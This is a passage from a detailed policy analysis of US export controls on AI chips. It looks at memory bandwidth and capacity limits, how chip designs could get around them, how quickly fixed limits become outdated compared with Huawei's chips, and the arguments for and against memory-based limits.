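Adiletta and colleagues recommend running prefill and decode on separate systems, which Nvidia's Dynamo software already supports. In their tests, H100s used 90 per cent of their rated power during prefill but only 34 per cent during decode. Separation adds a modest delay because the first system has to send the KV cache to the second after prefill. A 1.64-gigabyte cache takes about 33 milliseconds to send over a 50-gigabyte-per-second network connection.

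In September 2025, Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip specifically for prefill. It uses graphics memory instead of HBM, but its TPP is in the tens of thousands, so 3A090 would cover it regardless of its memory speed.

Running prefill and decode on separate chips gets around a rule that controls only chips exceeding both limits, as the pairing of a prefill chip with the H20 showed. It can't get around a rule that controls chips exceeding either limit, because the prefill chip must still stay under the TPP limit and the decode chip under the bandwidth limit. But it makes complying with that rule cheaper, because the prefill chip can use inexpensive memory and the decode chip can have a small processor.

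The decode chip doesn't need an advanced factory either. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that memory bandwidth doesn't depend on transistor size, and that HBM2 connections exist even on 16-nanometre chips. It estimates that moving from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one speeds up typical AI work, including language models, by at most 2.9 times. An older process also fits less computing power into each square millimetre, and this lower performance density makes it easier to stay outside 3A090. The designer would still have to buy HBM or other fast memory.

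### Slower memory clocks

A chip maker can also run fast memory below its rated speed. This takes almost no design work, but someone may be able to restore the full speed after the sale.

Chip designers could meet a bandwidth limit by selling a card with memory that can later be run faster. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W* reports that an overclocker took apart this gaming card and found memory chips rated at 30 gigabits per second on each data line, although the card normally runs them at 28. Wccftech's *GALAX GeForce RTX 5090 D Sets Insane World Records* reports that another team reached 36, which would raise the card's bandwidth from 1,792 to about 2,300 gigabytes per second. That team used special firmware with a power limit of 2,000 watts, a setup no data centre would run.

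The RTX 5090D V2 needs a much smaller overclock, reaching 1,400 gigabytes per second if the owner raises the memory clock by just over 4 per cent. At 30 gigabits per second per line, its twelve channels would supply 1,440 gigabytes per second. A card that complies when it leaves the factory can therefore exceed the limit after an ordinary overclock, if the V2 has the same memory chips as the older card.

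Restoring the four disabled channels is much harder, because the owner would have to enable them on the processor and solder on four more memory chips. Disabling channels is therefore a more durable limit than lowering the clock. Software limits are the weakest. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia used one on the RTX 5090D, restricting its AI speed in the driver, the program that controls the card.

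Data-centre chips are harder for owners to modify, because modern Nvidia GPUs run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The main risk is that a maker, or someone with its signing keys, later releases firmware that makes the chip faster. The January definitions don't mention speeds a chip could reach after reprogramming. A slowed chip could pass the laboratory test, but the exporter would have to explain the change in specifications, which should at least alert BIS to the reduced clock.

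### Ways around a capacity limit

A cap on each chip's memory capacity would be easier to avoid than a bandwidth limit, because a model can be split across several chips. DeepSeek V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes in 8-bit form. With a cap of 90 gigabytes per chip, an operator would need at least eight chips to hold them. If BIS halved the cap to 45 gigabytes, the operator would need at least 15.

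Those additional chips also add bandwidth. Adiletta and colleagues note that if a model fits on one GPU, using two doubles the bandwidth and halves the capacity that each one needs. Sixteen chips with the H20's memory speed have a combined bandwidth of 64,000 gigabytes per second, twice that of eight. A low cap on memory capacity could therefore push buyers towards systems that answer each user faster.

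The operator needs more processors, links and electricity for this. Eight extra chips would use about 1.9 kilowatts during decode if each drew 34 per cent of the standard H100's 700-watt rating. Chips also wait for one another more often, and each memory read is smaller.

#### High bandwidth with low capacity

Memory makers could also design stacks for such a system. Adiletta and colleagues call their version HBM-CO, for capacity-optimised high-bandwidth memory. An HBM stack contains groups of four DRAM layers, and the first group is enough to use the whole connection to the processor. Additional groups add capacity but no bandwidth, as do many of the storage blocks within each layer. HBM-CO leaves out these extra groups and blocks.

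| | HBM3E stack | HBM-CO example |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (gigabytes) | 48 | 0.75 |
| Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,280 | 256 |
| Time to read the whole stack (milliseconds) | 37.5 | 2.9 |
| Energy per bit (trillionths of a joule) | 3.44 | 1.45 |

The smaller stack costs 1.81 times as much per gigabyte, partly because every stack needs a base die regardless of its capacity. But it stores so much less that Adiletta and colleagues estimate its total cost is 35 times lower. They estimate that it provides five times as much bandwidth per dollar, although their own figures for cost and bandwidth imply about seven times as much.

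Sixteen of these stacks would give a chip 4,096 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, slightly more than an H20, with only 12 gigabytes of memory. Six such chips would have just enough memory to hold the 70-billion-weight model in 8-bit form, and together they could generate at most about 350 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 57 for one H20. Any plausible capacity cap would allow these chips, but a bandwidth limit would catch each one because HBM-CO reduces capacity without reducing bandwidth.

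No company sells HBM-CO, and the evidence for it comes from simulation. For Llama 3 405B, Adiletta and colleagues' simulated system had up to 45 times lower latency than H100s with the same total power. This best-case result depends on their new processor design as well as on HBM-CO.

#### High capacity with low bandwidth

A bandwidth limit without a capacity limit encourages designers to do the opposite and sell chips with a lot of slow memory for bulk work, like Zhang and colleagues' design with 512 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Such a chip wouldn't suit a customer who needs each answer quickly.

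A rule with both limits would block this route only if buyers couldn't add memory later, and they sometimes can when the memory sits on the circuit board. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's China-exclusive RTX 6000D reportedly gets lukewarm reception in China* mentions modified RTX 5090s on sale in China with "massively expanded memory capacities". The RTX Pro 6000, which uses the same die design as the RTX 5090, has 96 gigabytes on 16 channels, or 6 gigabytes per channel. At that rate, the twelve channels of an RTX 5090D V2 could hold 72 gigabytes instead of 24, if a workshop found firmware that supported it. HBM is much harder to replace because it is inside the processor's package.

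### Wording that would close the gaps

The workarounds differ greatly in cost, and small changes to the controls' wording would stop some of them. "January status" in the table refers to BIS's January 2026 definitions.

| Workaround | Main cost | January status | Wording that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several separate chips | Extra chips, and tokens that take 9 to 18 per cent longer in the example | Each chip counts separately | Bandwidth per square millimetre of die, or a total for each data centre |
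| Several dies in one package | Some extra packaging | Unclear | A limit per package |
| SRAM | Hundreds of chips for a large model | Not counted | A limit on all types of memory |
| Flash | Slow writing and wear | Not counted | A limit on all types of memory |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | Heat and low capacity | Counted | No change needed |
| DRAM at the end of a link | Link capacity, of which reads can use only half | Counted as DRAM or interconnect | Limits on links and on the sum |
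| Separate prefill and decode chips | A second chip and a short transfer | Each chip counts separately | Control of chips above either limit |
| Slower memory clock | Lower speed until someone reverses it | Counted at the declared speed | "Have or are programmable to have" |
| Pooling under a capacity cap | Processors, links and power | Capacity reported but not limited | A total for each data centre |

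Some of these changes would be easy. BIS could apply the limit to "all processing dies in a package, taken together". It could also bring back the phrase "programmable to have" from its 2022 rule and base the limit on the rated speed of the installed memory. An RTX 5090D V2 with memory chips rated at 30 gigabits per second per pin would then count as having 1,440 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, which exceeds a limit of 1,400.

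For separate chips, BIS has a precedent in performance density, which already targets small chips that buyers could combine. The equivalent for memory is a finished chip's DRAM bandwidth divided by its die area:

| Chip | DRAM bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Die area (square millimetres) | Bandwidth per square millimetre |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 | About 814 | 4.9 |
| H100 | 3,350 | 814 | 4.1 |
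| RTX 5090 | 1,792 | 750 | 2.4 |
| L20 | 864 | 609 | 1.4 |

A limit of 3 would separate the two chips with HBM from the two with graphics memory. It would also catch each of the three chips that together replace an H20, because each still has a ratio of 4.9. The designer could meet the limit by enlarging each die from 271 to at least 444 square millimetres, but would have to pay for the extra silicon. IFP's HBM option would catch the same three chips without a new measure, though it doesn't cover graphics memory.

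A limit on all types of memory is much harder to write. Almost every processor has SRAM caches, which are far faster than DRAM, so a plain limit on total memory bandwidth would cover a lot of ordinary hardware. Exempting small caches wouldn't solve this, because some of AMD's EPYC 9005 server processors have 512 megabytes of cache, more than twice as much memory as a Groq chip. BIS could exempt CPUs, as S. 4456 does, and count on-chip memory only when it is large enough to hold a substantial part of a model's weights. But a Groq chip holds only about a third of a per cent of a 70-billion-weight model, so BIS would have to judge all the chips a customer buys together.

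## How quickly would a fixed memory limit go out of date?

Better wording can close gaps in what a memory limit covers, but a fixed limit still goes out of date as chipmakers release faster memory. The chips American companies may sell to China can then fall further behind the ones they sell at home. Chinese chips can also surpass the limit, which then blocks American chips that are no better than what Chinese buyers can get from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

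### Growth rates since 2007

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured progress across 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They used theoretical peak figures, mostly from Nvidia's own documents, and fitted each specification to an exponential curve:

specification = α × e^(βt)

Here t is the year, α sets the starting level and β sets the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ β. The curve was fitted to all the chips, and separately to the best chip of each year, chosen by average speed across 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic.

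| Specification | Best chips, growth per year | Best chips, doubling time (years) | All chips, growth per year | All chips, doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic speed | 68.7% | 1.32 | 62.3% | 1.43 |
| Memory bandwidth | 29.6% | 2.68 | 22.6% | 3.41 |
| Memory capacity | 29.8% | 2.66 | 23.4% | 3.29 |

At the rates for the best chips, arithmetic speed rises about 14-fold in five years and bandwidth about 3.6-fold. A fixed TPP limit therefore goes out of date roughly twice as fast as a fixed bandwidth limit. 16-bit speed is a reasonable proxy for TPP on most chips, although TPP has grown faster than 16-bit speed on Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. The rates for all chips are lower, partly because that group includes many cards with graphics memory, whose bandwidth grew by only about 13 per cent a year.

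Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimated how far export controls hold Chinese buyers back. Nvidia's B300, its best chip of 2025, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. The gap shrank to 3.54 times when the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia export the H200. Those figures leave out memory. The gap in memory bandwidth is smaller, as the B300 has only twice the H20's bandwidth and 1.7 times the H200's.

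### Where the three limits stand

Here are Nvidia's main data-centre chips since 2022, with their bandwidth as a multiple of each limit:

| Chip | Year | Capacity (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Multiple of 1,400 | Multiple of 4,100 | Multiple of 6,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 3,350 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 | 4,800 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| B200 | 2024 | 192 | 8,000 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
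| B300 | 2025 | 270 | 8,000 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 | 19,200 | 13.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

Nvidia's A100 passed 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth in 2020, years before anyone proposed that figure as a limit. When BIS adopted a ceiling of 6,500 gigabytes per second in January 2026, Nvidia's B300 was 23 per cent above it. Rubin, which Nvidia describes as in full production, has three times the bandwidth the ceiling allows, so most of the gap between the ceiling and Nvidia's chips opened within a year.

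Nvidia lowered Rubin's official memory bandwidth figure during 2026. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported that Nvidia had quietly edited the specifications. The Hungarian site PCWPlus, in *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, reported a cut from 22,000 to 19,200 gigabytes per second. The figure for Nvidia's eight-chip Rubin server fell further, to about 16,000 per chip.

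Starting from 19,200 in December 2026, the time until the best chip has a given multiple of a limit's bandwidth is

years = 2.68 × log₂(limit × multiple ÷ 19,200)

| Limit (gigabytes per second) | Best chip has 5 times the limit | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | Already passed in 2024 | Already passed in 2026 | 2028 |
| 4,100 | 2027 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 6,500 | End of 2028 | 2031 | 2034 |

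These dates are rough because bandwidth grows in jumps. It didn't change between the B200 and the B300, then rose 2.4-fold with Rubin, which would take more than three years at the long-run rate. Between the H100 and Rubin, it doubled about every 1.6 years. If that pace continued, the tenfold dates for the 4,100 and 6,500 limits would come earlier, in 2028 and 2029. At the slower rate for all chips, they would come later, in 2030 and 2032.

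There are also reasons to expect slower growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue, because many recent gains came from steps that may soon give diminishing returns, such as lower precision and packages with several dies. Memory is also scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes test versions of Rubin's successor with as little as 192 gigabytes, a third less than Rubin. For the next few years, a cap on capacity might therefore go out of date more slowly than a cap on bandwidth, even though capacity and bandwidth have grown at nearly the same rate over the long run.

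Whether a growing gap is a problem depends on the purpose of the limit. An official who wants to hold Chinese hardware at a fixed level would welcome the gap, although 4-bit models and other software advances let buyers do more with the same hardware. An official who wants Chinese companies to keep buying American chips would have to raise the limit as Huawei's chips improved.

### A limit tied to China's best chip

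Representative John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, proposed a limit of the second kind in August 2025. In a letter, he asked the Commerce Secretary to adopt a "rolling technical threshold" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). American companies could sell chips no more than marginally better than the most advanced chip China could make itself "at a commercially relevant scale". He rejected limits based on American chips, such as allowing the fourth-best model or one with half the performance of the best, because the chips Chinese buyers could get would then improve as fast as America's.

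The threshold would use TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth, but not memory capacity. BIS would set the numbers from a yearly medium- or high-confidence intelligence assessment of Chinese chips. Moolenaar also wanted the threshold to apply to chips that Chinese customers rent through American cloud companies.

Alongside the limit on each chip, he proposed capping China's total computing power at 10 per cent of America's, counting both Chinese-made chips and imports. He warned that chips under the per-chip limit could otherwise harm the United States if China acquired enough of them.

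The letter gives no unit for this total, and the choice of unit matters a lot for memory. Suppose that America's computing power came entirely from B300s, each with a TPP of 54,000, and that China filled its 10 per cent with H20s. For every American B300, China could have 2.3 H20s, with a combined memory bandwidth of about 9,100 gigabytes per second, compared with the B300's 8,000. China would have a tenth of America's computing power, measured by TPP, but 14 per cent more memory bandwidth. This is an extreme case, because China would need more than twice as many chips as America, but a second cap on total bandwidth would rule it out.

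### Memory in Chinese chips

The next table shows what a bandwidth limit would be if BIS based it on each of Huawei's main chips and read "marginal" as 10 per cent. The letter doesn't define the word, so 10 per cent is only an illustration.

| Chip | Release | Capacity (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Limit with a 10 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Early 2025 | 128 | 3,200 | 3,520 |
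| Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 128 | 1,600 | 1,760 |
| Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 96 or 144 | 4,000 | 4,400 |
| Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | 288 | 9,600 | 10,560 |

The 910C's figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, and those for the 950PR and 950DT are from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The two 950s use the same processor dies, but Huawei gave the 950PR slower memory for prefill and the 950DT faster memory for decode. The 960DT's figures are less certain because they come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian report based on another outlet's account.

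All four chips exceed the 1,400 limit on memory bandwidth in the GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH bills. Even one of Huawei's slower products, the Atlas 350 card built on the 950PR, has a bandwidth of 1,400, according to a report cited by the market research firm TrendForce. The limit is therefore already out of date in the second sense for bandwidth per chip, though a shortage of HBM restricts how many fast chips Huawei can make.

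A moving limit would vary widely depending on which chip BIS chose as the reference. The H20, at 4,000 gigabytes per second, would exceed a limit based on the 950PR or the 910C but would be legal under one based on the 950DT. The H200 would exceed all three limits. If the 960DT arrives as reported, the bandwidth limit would more than double, and the H200 would fall well below it.

The other measures might still rule out the H200. By Epoch AI's figures, the 950 has a TPP of about 8,000 on roughly 800 square millimetres of processor dies, or a performance density of about 10. The H200's is 19.4. Epoch AI expects the 960 to double the 950's performance using the same manufacturing process, so the extra speed would have to come mainly from more silicon, which doesn't raise density much. If a chip had to pass all four measures, density would probably be the hardest for Nvidia to meet.

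### Checking the figures

"Commercially relevant scale" is hard to define. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which 750,000 are 950PRs, 430,000 are 910Cs and 320,000 are 950DTs. The 950PR, the most common of the three, has the slowest memory, while the 950DT has the fastest and makes up about a fifth of output. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives 30 September as the start of the Ascend 950 cloud service in China, so an assessment written in the summer might have left out the Ascend 950.

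It is also unclear how BIS would treat Chinese chips with foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a disassembled 910C contained processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix. Under a strict reading of "produce domestically", the 910C wouldn't count. Production estimates also depend on whether such chips are included. Moolenaar cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips in 2025 by itself, while Epoch AI later estimated that the company produced 800,000 that year, many with foreign components.

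Outside analysts have disagreed even on basic specifications. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote that Huawei had cut the 910C's specifications to match those of its predecessor, the 910B, perhaps because of manufacturing problems. Later figures for the 910C are hard to reconcile with that claim. Epoch AI inferred the 950PR's memory type partly from a purported photograph, in which the memory sits too far from the processor dies to be HBM.

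Speed claims need at least as much care. Downing (2026), in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, claims 1,589 tokens per second per chip for M4 on the 950DT, matching rival models on Nvidia's GB300. The 950DT has half the B300's memory bandwidth, and MiniMax compared different models on the two chips, so M4's design may explain the result more than Huawei's hardware does. An agency that set a limit based on claims like this could badly overrate the chip. Bandwidth is easier to verify, because an agency that obtained a 950DT could measure it directly.

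A proposed government study would collect much of the data needed to keep a memory limit up to date. Representative James Moylan of Guam offered it in June 2026 as an amendment to the defence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The Commerce Department would have to report within 180 days of enactment and then every year for three years. Its reports would list the memory capacity, memory bandwidth, processing power, interconnect bandwidth, die size and production numbers of chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers. The department would also measure how many tokens per second the chips produce when running models trained on other companies' hardware. The study wouldn't change any export limit, but BIS could use it to set a rolling threshold or decide when to revise a fixed one.

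### The power to change the numbers

The AI OVERWATCH Act would set fixed limits that BIS could later revise. Under the U.S. Senate's April 2026 text, BIS could start revising them 24 months after the Commerce Department submits a national AI strategy to Congress. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, but it freezes new licences until the strategy is submitted, which gives exporters a reason to want it soon.

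To change a limit, BIS would then have to:

- find that the change has no adverse effect on national security
- consult two congressional committees at least 30 days in advance
- help update the strategy and send it to those committees
- win a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, a group of government agencies

If Commerce submitted the strategy in early 2027, the earliest change would come in early 2029. At the long-run growth rate, the best American chip would by then have a memory bandwidth of about 32,000 gigabytes per second, 23 times the limit of 1,400. Epoch AI reports that Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in late 2028 with a bandwidth of 14,400 gigabytes per second, about ten times the limit.

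The waiting period seems to restrict BIS mainly when it wants to loosen controls. The bill also covers any chip classified under 3A090 and doesn't freeze that entry's thresholds, so BIS could probably tighten 3A090 at any time and bring more chips under the bill. But BIS couldn't raise the 1,400 limit until the two years had passed. Even then, BIS could more easily show that a lower limit was harmless to national security than that a higher one was.

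### Fixed or moving limits

Fixed limits are easier for companies to plan around. Designers choose a chip's memory years before they sell it, and with a published limit they know what they may build for China. Under a rolling threshold, they would have to guess what Huawei would be making when their chip was ready. Huawei's public roadmap would help, but it changes. TrendForce listed the Ascend 960 for the end of 2027, and ServerNews now expects the first version in the first quarter. A wrong guess could leave Nvidia with chips it couldn't sell, as the H20 letter did in 2025.

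A rolling threshold would track Chinese progress better than a fixed one, but with yearly updates it could still fall far behind. If BIS finished an assessment just before the 960DT went on sale, its limit would be based on a chip with less than half the 960DT's bandwidth for most of a year. A limit that is too low is fairly safe for security, since it delays sales rather than allowing them too early. A limit that is too high is harder to correct, because BIS can lower it but can't recover chips already in China.

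The rolling threshold would also give many people a stake in how good Chinese chips appear. Nvidia would benefit from a high assessment, which would let it sell faster products. American AI developers and cloud companies would benefit from a low one if, as Moolenaar argues, even moderately better chips would help their Chinese competitors. Impressive specifications help Huawei attract customers and investors, but they would also raise the limit and allow more competition from Nvidia.

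Even accurate specifications could mislead, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's and uses the hardware less efficiently. An American chip with the same bandwidth and TPP as a 950DT would probably run faster in practice, so a limit that matched Huawei's datasheet would allow exports of a faster chip than Huawei's even if BIS added no margin.

BIS could avoid relying on Chinese figures by raising a bandwidth limit on a published schedule. If the limit started at 1,400 and rose by 29.6 per cent a year, the long-run rate for Nvidia's best chips, it would reach about 3,050 after three years and 5,100 after five. Companies could plan around the schedule, and nobody would gain from exaggerating what Huawei can do. But the schedule would not reflect actual Chinese progress, and the rate would need revision if memory growth sped up or stalled.

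## What are the arguments for and against limiting chips by memory?

Some objections to memory limits apply to any restriction on AI chips. People who think controls cost American companies too much revenue, or that Chinese developers will always get around them, would oppose a TPP limit for the same reasons. Other arguments are specific to memory. China struggles to make HBM, American buyers are short of it, and a low limit might cover products that have little to do with AI. Some critics favour strict controls but think the number of chips sold matters more than each chip's specifications.

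### China's shortage of HBM

HBM is probably the part of an AI chip that China finds hardest to make. The United States blocks most sales of HBM to China, but American AI chips come with HBM already installed. A chip export rule that ignores memory therefore lets chip sales undo much of the HBM control.

Most of the evidence is in Grunewald and Akula's *High-Bandwidth Memory* (AI Frontiers, February 2026). HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control 97 per cent of HBM wafer production. At the time, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, was producing second-generation HBM, comparable to what Korean companies first made in 2016. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already identified HBM as the bottleneck for Huawei.

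Huawei has relied mainly on a stockpile of imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM). AI Frontiers reports that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million HBM stacks from Samsung while the US government was signalling the December 2024 control, and that Chinese companies bought another 7 million in the month before it took effect. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

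The article's best guess was that China could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, enough for 600,000 chips comparable to the H100. These figures are consistent only if each "die" is a complete stack. With eight stacks per chip and 70 per cent of the finished chips working, 7 million stacks would be enough for about 610,000 chips. Seven million single dies, assembled into stacks of eight, would be enough for fewer than 80,000.

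Later reports make the larger figure look too high. Around June, Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* cited Korean reporting that CXMT was still testing HBM3 and was unlikely to mass-produce it in 2026. By August CXMT was making small quantities of the newer HBM3E, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips*, and several Chinese chip designers, including Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, were testing it. In October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that the company would begin production with as little as 20 per cent of its chips usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) gives a range of 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT must make 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix for each usable one.

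*CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) links CXMT's decision to China's memory shortage and to restrictions on equipment imports. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying who made it.

Each H200, by comparison, contains six stacks of HBM3E. A million H200s, roughly the most that the January 2026 volume cap allows, would bring 6 million stacks into China. That is nearly as many as the February guess for China's whole output, and the imported stacks would be of a newer type.

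The best reply is that BIS intended the HBM control more narrowly, to slow China's production of its own AI chips. Huawei can't easily take the memory out of an H200 and put it in an Ascend. Extraction has happened with products designed to allow it. AI Frontiers describes Taiwanese companies that reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that Chinese buyers could remove it, though SemiAnalysis believes this route has since closed. But an ordinary H200 gives a Chinese AI developer more computing power without giving a Chinese chipmaker more memory. Whether the sale undermines the policy therefore depends on whether the policy is meant to hold back China's AI developers or its chipmakers.

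### Revenue and software dependence

Supporters of exports also argue that selling American chips weakens Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the government wanted to sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told investors in May 2025 that China would have AI either way, and that what mattered was whether its market ran on American platforms. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales, Nvidia praised "a thoughtful balance that is great for America" (quoted in Moretti 2026, *U.S. chip policy on China*). The US government also takes 25 per cent of each sale.

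ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) addresses whether to restrict commercial sales to China at all, rather than whether to limit chips by memory. The think tank accepts restrictions on sales to the Chinese military but calls cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease".

A narrower version of this argument holds that the United States should sell China inference chips but withhold training chips, which is roughly what a TPP limit without a memory limit does. The reasoning, as a reader set it out in a comment on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, is that inference may come to make up more than 90 per cent of demand for AI computing, and if Chinese companies win that market, they can spend the profits on developing training chips. The same reader thought the argument "falls apart"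 once developers train models with reinforcement learning, because inference chips then help to build better models too. Somala similarly argues in *Ban the H20* that US controls overlook how much inference now contributes to AI progress.

The revenue argument also depends on Nvidia's sales replacing Huawei's. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI thinks the most important reason Western hardware dominates is probably that China can't make enough chips. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, blocking Nvidia's sales doesn't increase Huawei's.

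Huawei can raise its prices, though. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (2026), a summary of Taiwanese reporting, puts the price of a new Ascend 950DT at 250,000 yuan, or about $35,000, compared with a reported $27,000 for an H200 offered to China. The H200 has 20 per cent more memory bandwidth and about twice the TPP. Some of Huawei's extra revenue goes to memory dealers, since Chinese chip companies pay several times the international price for HBM on the grey market. Competition from Nvidia would probably still reduce Huawei's profits, so the argument still has some force even while Huawei is short of supply.

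Production figures don't rebut the software argument as easily. Developers who write for Nvidia's chips have less reason to improve Huawei's software, and if many of them worked on Huawei's Ascend chips instead, they would gradually fix that software's problems. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Baidu and Ant Group have trained large models on Chinese hardware, and attributes the push for an alternative to Nvidia partly to US restrictions.

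But the United States can preserve this dependence only if the Chinese government allows it. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* found Chinese commentators divided over the H200. Some wanted the fastest available chips. Others warned against returning to a dependence China had only recently escaped, and cited the H20 as proof that Washington can withdraw access at any time. In an unverified comment on an Asia Society page, from about June 2026, a reader wrote that ten Chinese companies had US clearance to buy H200s but had received none because Beijing had told them to wait. Each sudden change in US policy strengthens the case for Chinese software, whether the limit is on memory or on TPP.

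### Better software and weaker chips

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) makes the best-known argument that hardware limits are futile. It examines how the Chinese company Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a large mixture-of-experts model whose weights and training code Tencent had published.

Tencent's documentation said it had used H20s. Gupta and colleagues then checked what the code alone would reveal:

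- It used a communication library that works only with Nvidia GPUs.
- It used a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's GPUs have supported for training only since the A100 generation.
- It let GPUs exchange data directly over a fast network, a feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products.

This narrowed the hardware to a few recent Nvidia data-centre chips but could not identify the H20, so the study relies on Tencent's own statement for that. Gupta and colleagues also found that Tencent had publicly reported using A100s for another model and that researchers on a related project had used H100s.

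The study shows that a company can train a strong model on H20s, but it does not measure how long the training took, what it cost or how an H100 would have compared. It puts the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, a figure from a hardware news site, although the H20's TPP is only 15 per cent of the H100's. Readers could easily underestimate how much slower training is on H20s. IFP estimates that it takes about six times as long as on the same number of H100s.

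Some of the study's evidence supports limiting chips by memory. Gupta and colleagues write that plenty of memory can be more important than fast processing, because GPUs that share a model must spend time communicating, which "drastically" slows training. Because each H20 has 96 gigabytes, Tencent didn't need gradient accumulation, a way of imitating large batches when memory is short. Tencent did use software that spread the model's data over many GPUs, but a tight capacity limit would have forced it to split the work more finely and lose more time to communication.

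Supporters of controls can accept nearly all of this and reply that the aim is to raise costs and limit scale. Several smaller chips generate responses more slowly than the one H20 they replace, and matching its bandwidth with RTX Pro 6000Ds costs more. Software improvements also work on American chips, so they help both countries even if Chinese developers need them more. There is some sign that scale is a constraint in China. The comment on the Asia Society page described months of capacity limits at DeepSeek and restricted sign-ups at Zhipu, another developer.

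Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) claims only that hardware controls by themselves won't prevent China from developing advanced AI, which is compatible with controls slowing China down. Gupta and colleagues want Washington to look beyond hardware by identifying dangerous uses of AI and regularly testing how well models trained on constrained chips can perform them. Their objection therefore applies to hardware thresholds in general and is not a reason to prefer TPP to memory.

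### Gaming cards, workstations and scientific computing

A low memory limit could also cover products that nobody bought for AI. The next table compares some of them with the 1,400-gigabyte limit in the GAIN AI and AI OVERWATCH bills, using the makers' specifications:

| Product | Main use | DRAM bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Reaches 1,400? | Does the data-centre exclusion help? |
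|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Gaming | 1,792 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | Gaming | 960 | 16 | No | Not needed |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000, workstation version | Design, film, engineering | 1,792 | 96 | Yes | Probably |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 5000 | Design, film, engineering | 1,344 | 48 | No | Not needed |
| Apple M3 Ultra | Desktop computers | 819 | Up to 512 | No | Not needed |
| NEC Vector Engine 20A | Scientific computing | 1,530 | 48 | Yes | No |

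For now, the exclusion for chips not meant for data centres affects very few consumer products. Of the seven standard desktop cards in Nvidia's RTX 50 series, only the 5090 exceeds 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The 5090 and the RTX Pro 6000 already need a licence because of their TPP, so the exclusion exempts them only from the bills' extra requirements. The RTX 5090D exceeded 1,400 GB/s without needing a licence for its TPP, but Nvidia has replaced it with the V2, which is below that limit.

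The exclusion would help more over time. If bandwidth on cards with graphics memory keeps growing by about 13 per cent a year, the RTX 5080's successor will reach 1,400 gigabytes per second roughly three years after the 5080's 2025 launch. The SAFE Chips Act's limit of 4,100 leaves more room, because the 5090 line would take almost seven years to reach it. A capacity limit would need the exclusion immediately, because a cap of 90 gigabytes on all attached memory would cover the RTX Pro 6000 and some versions of an Apple desktop.

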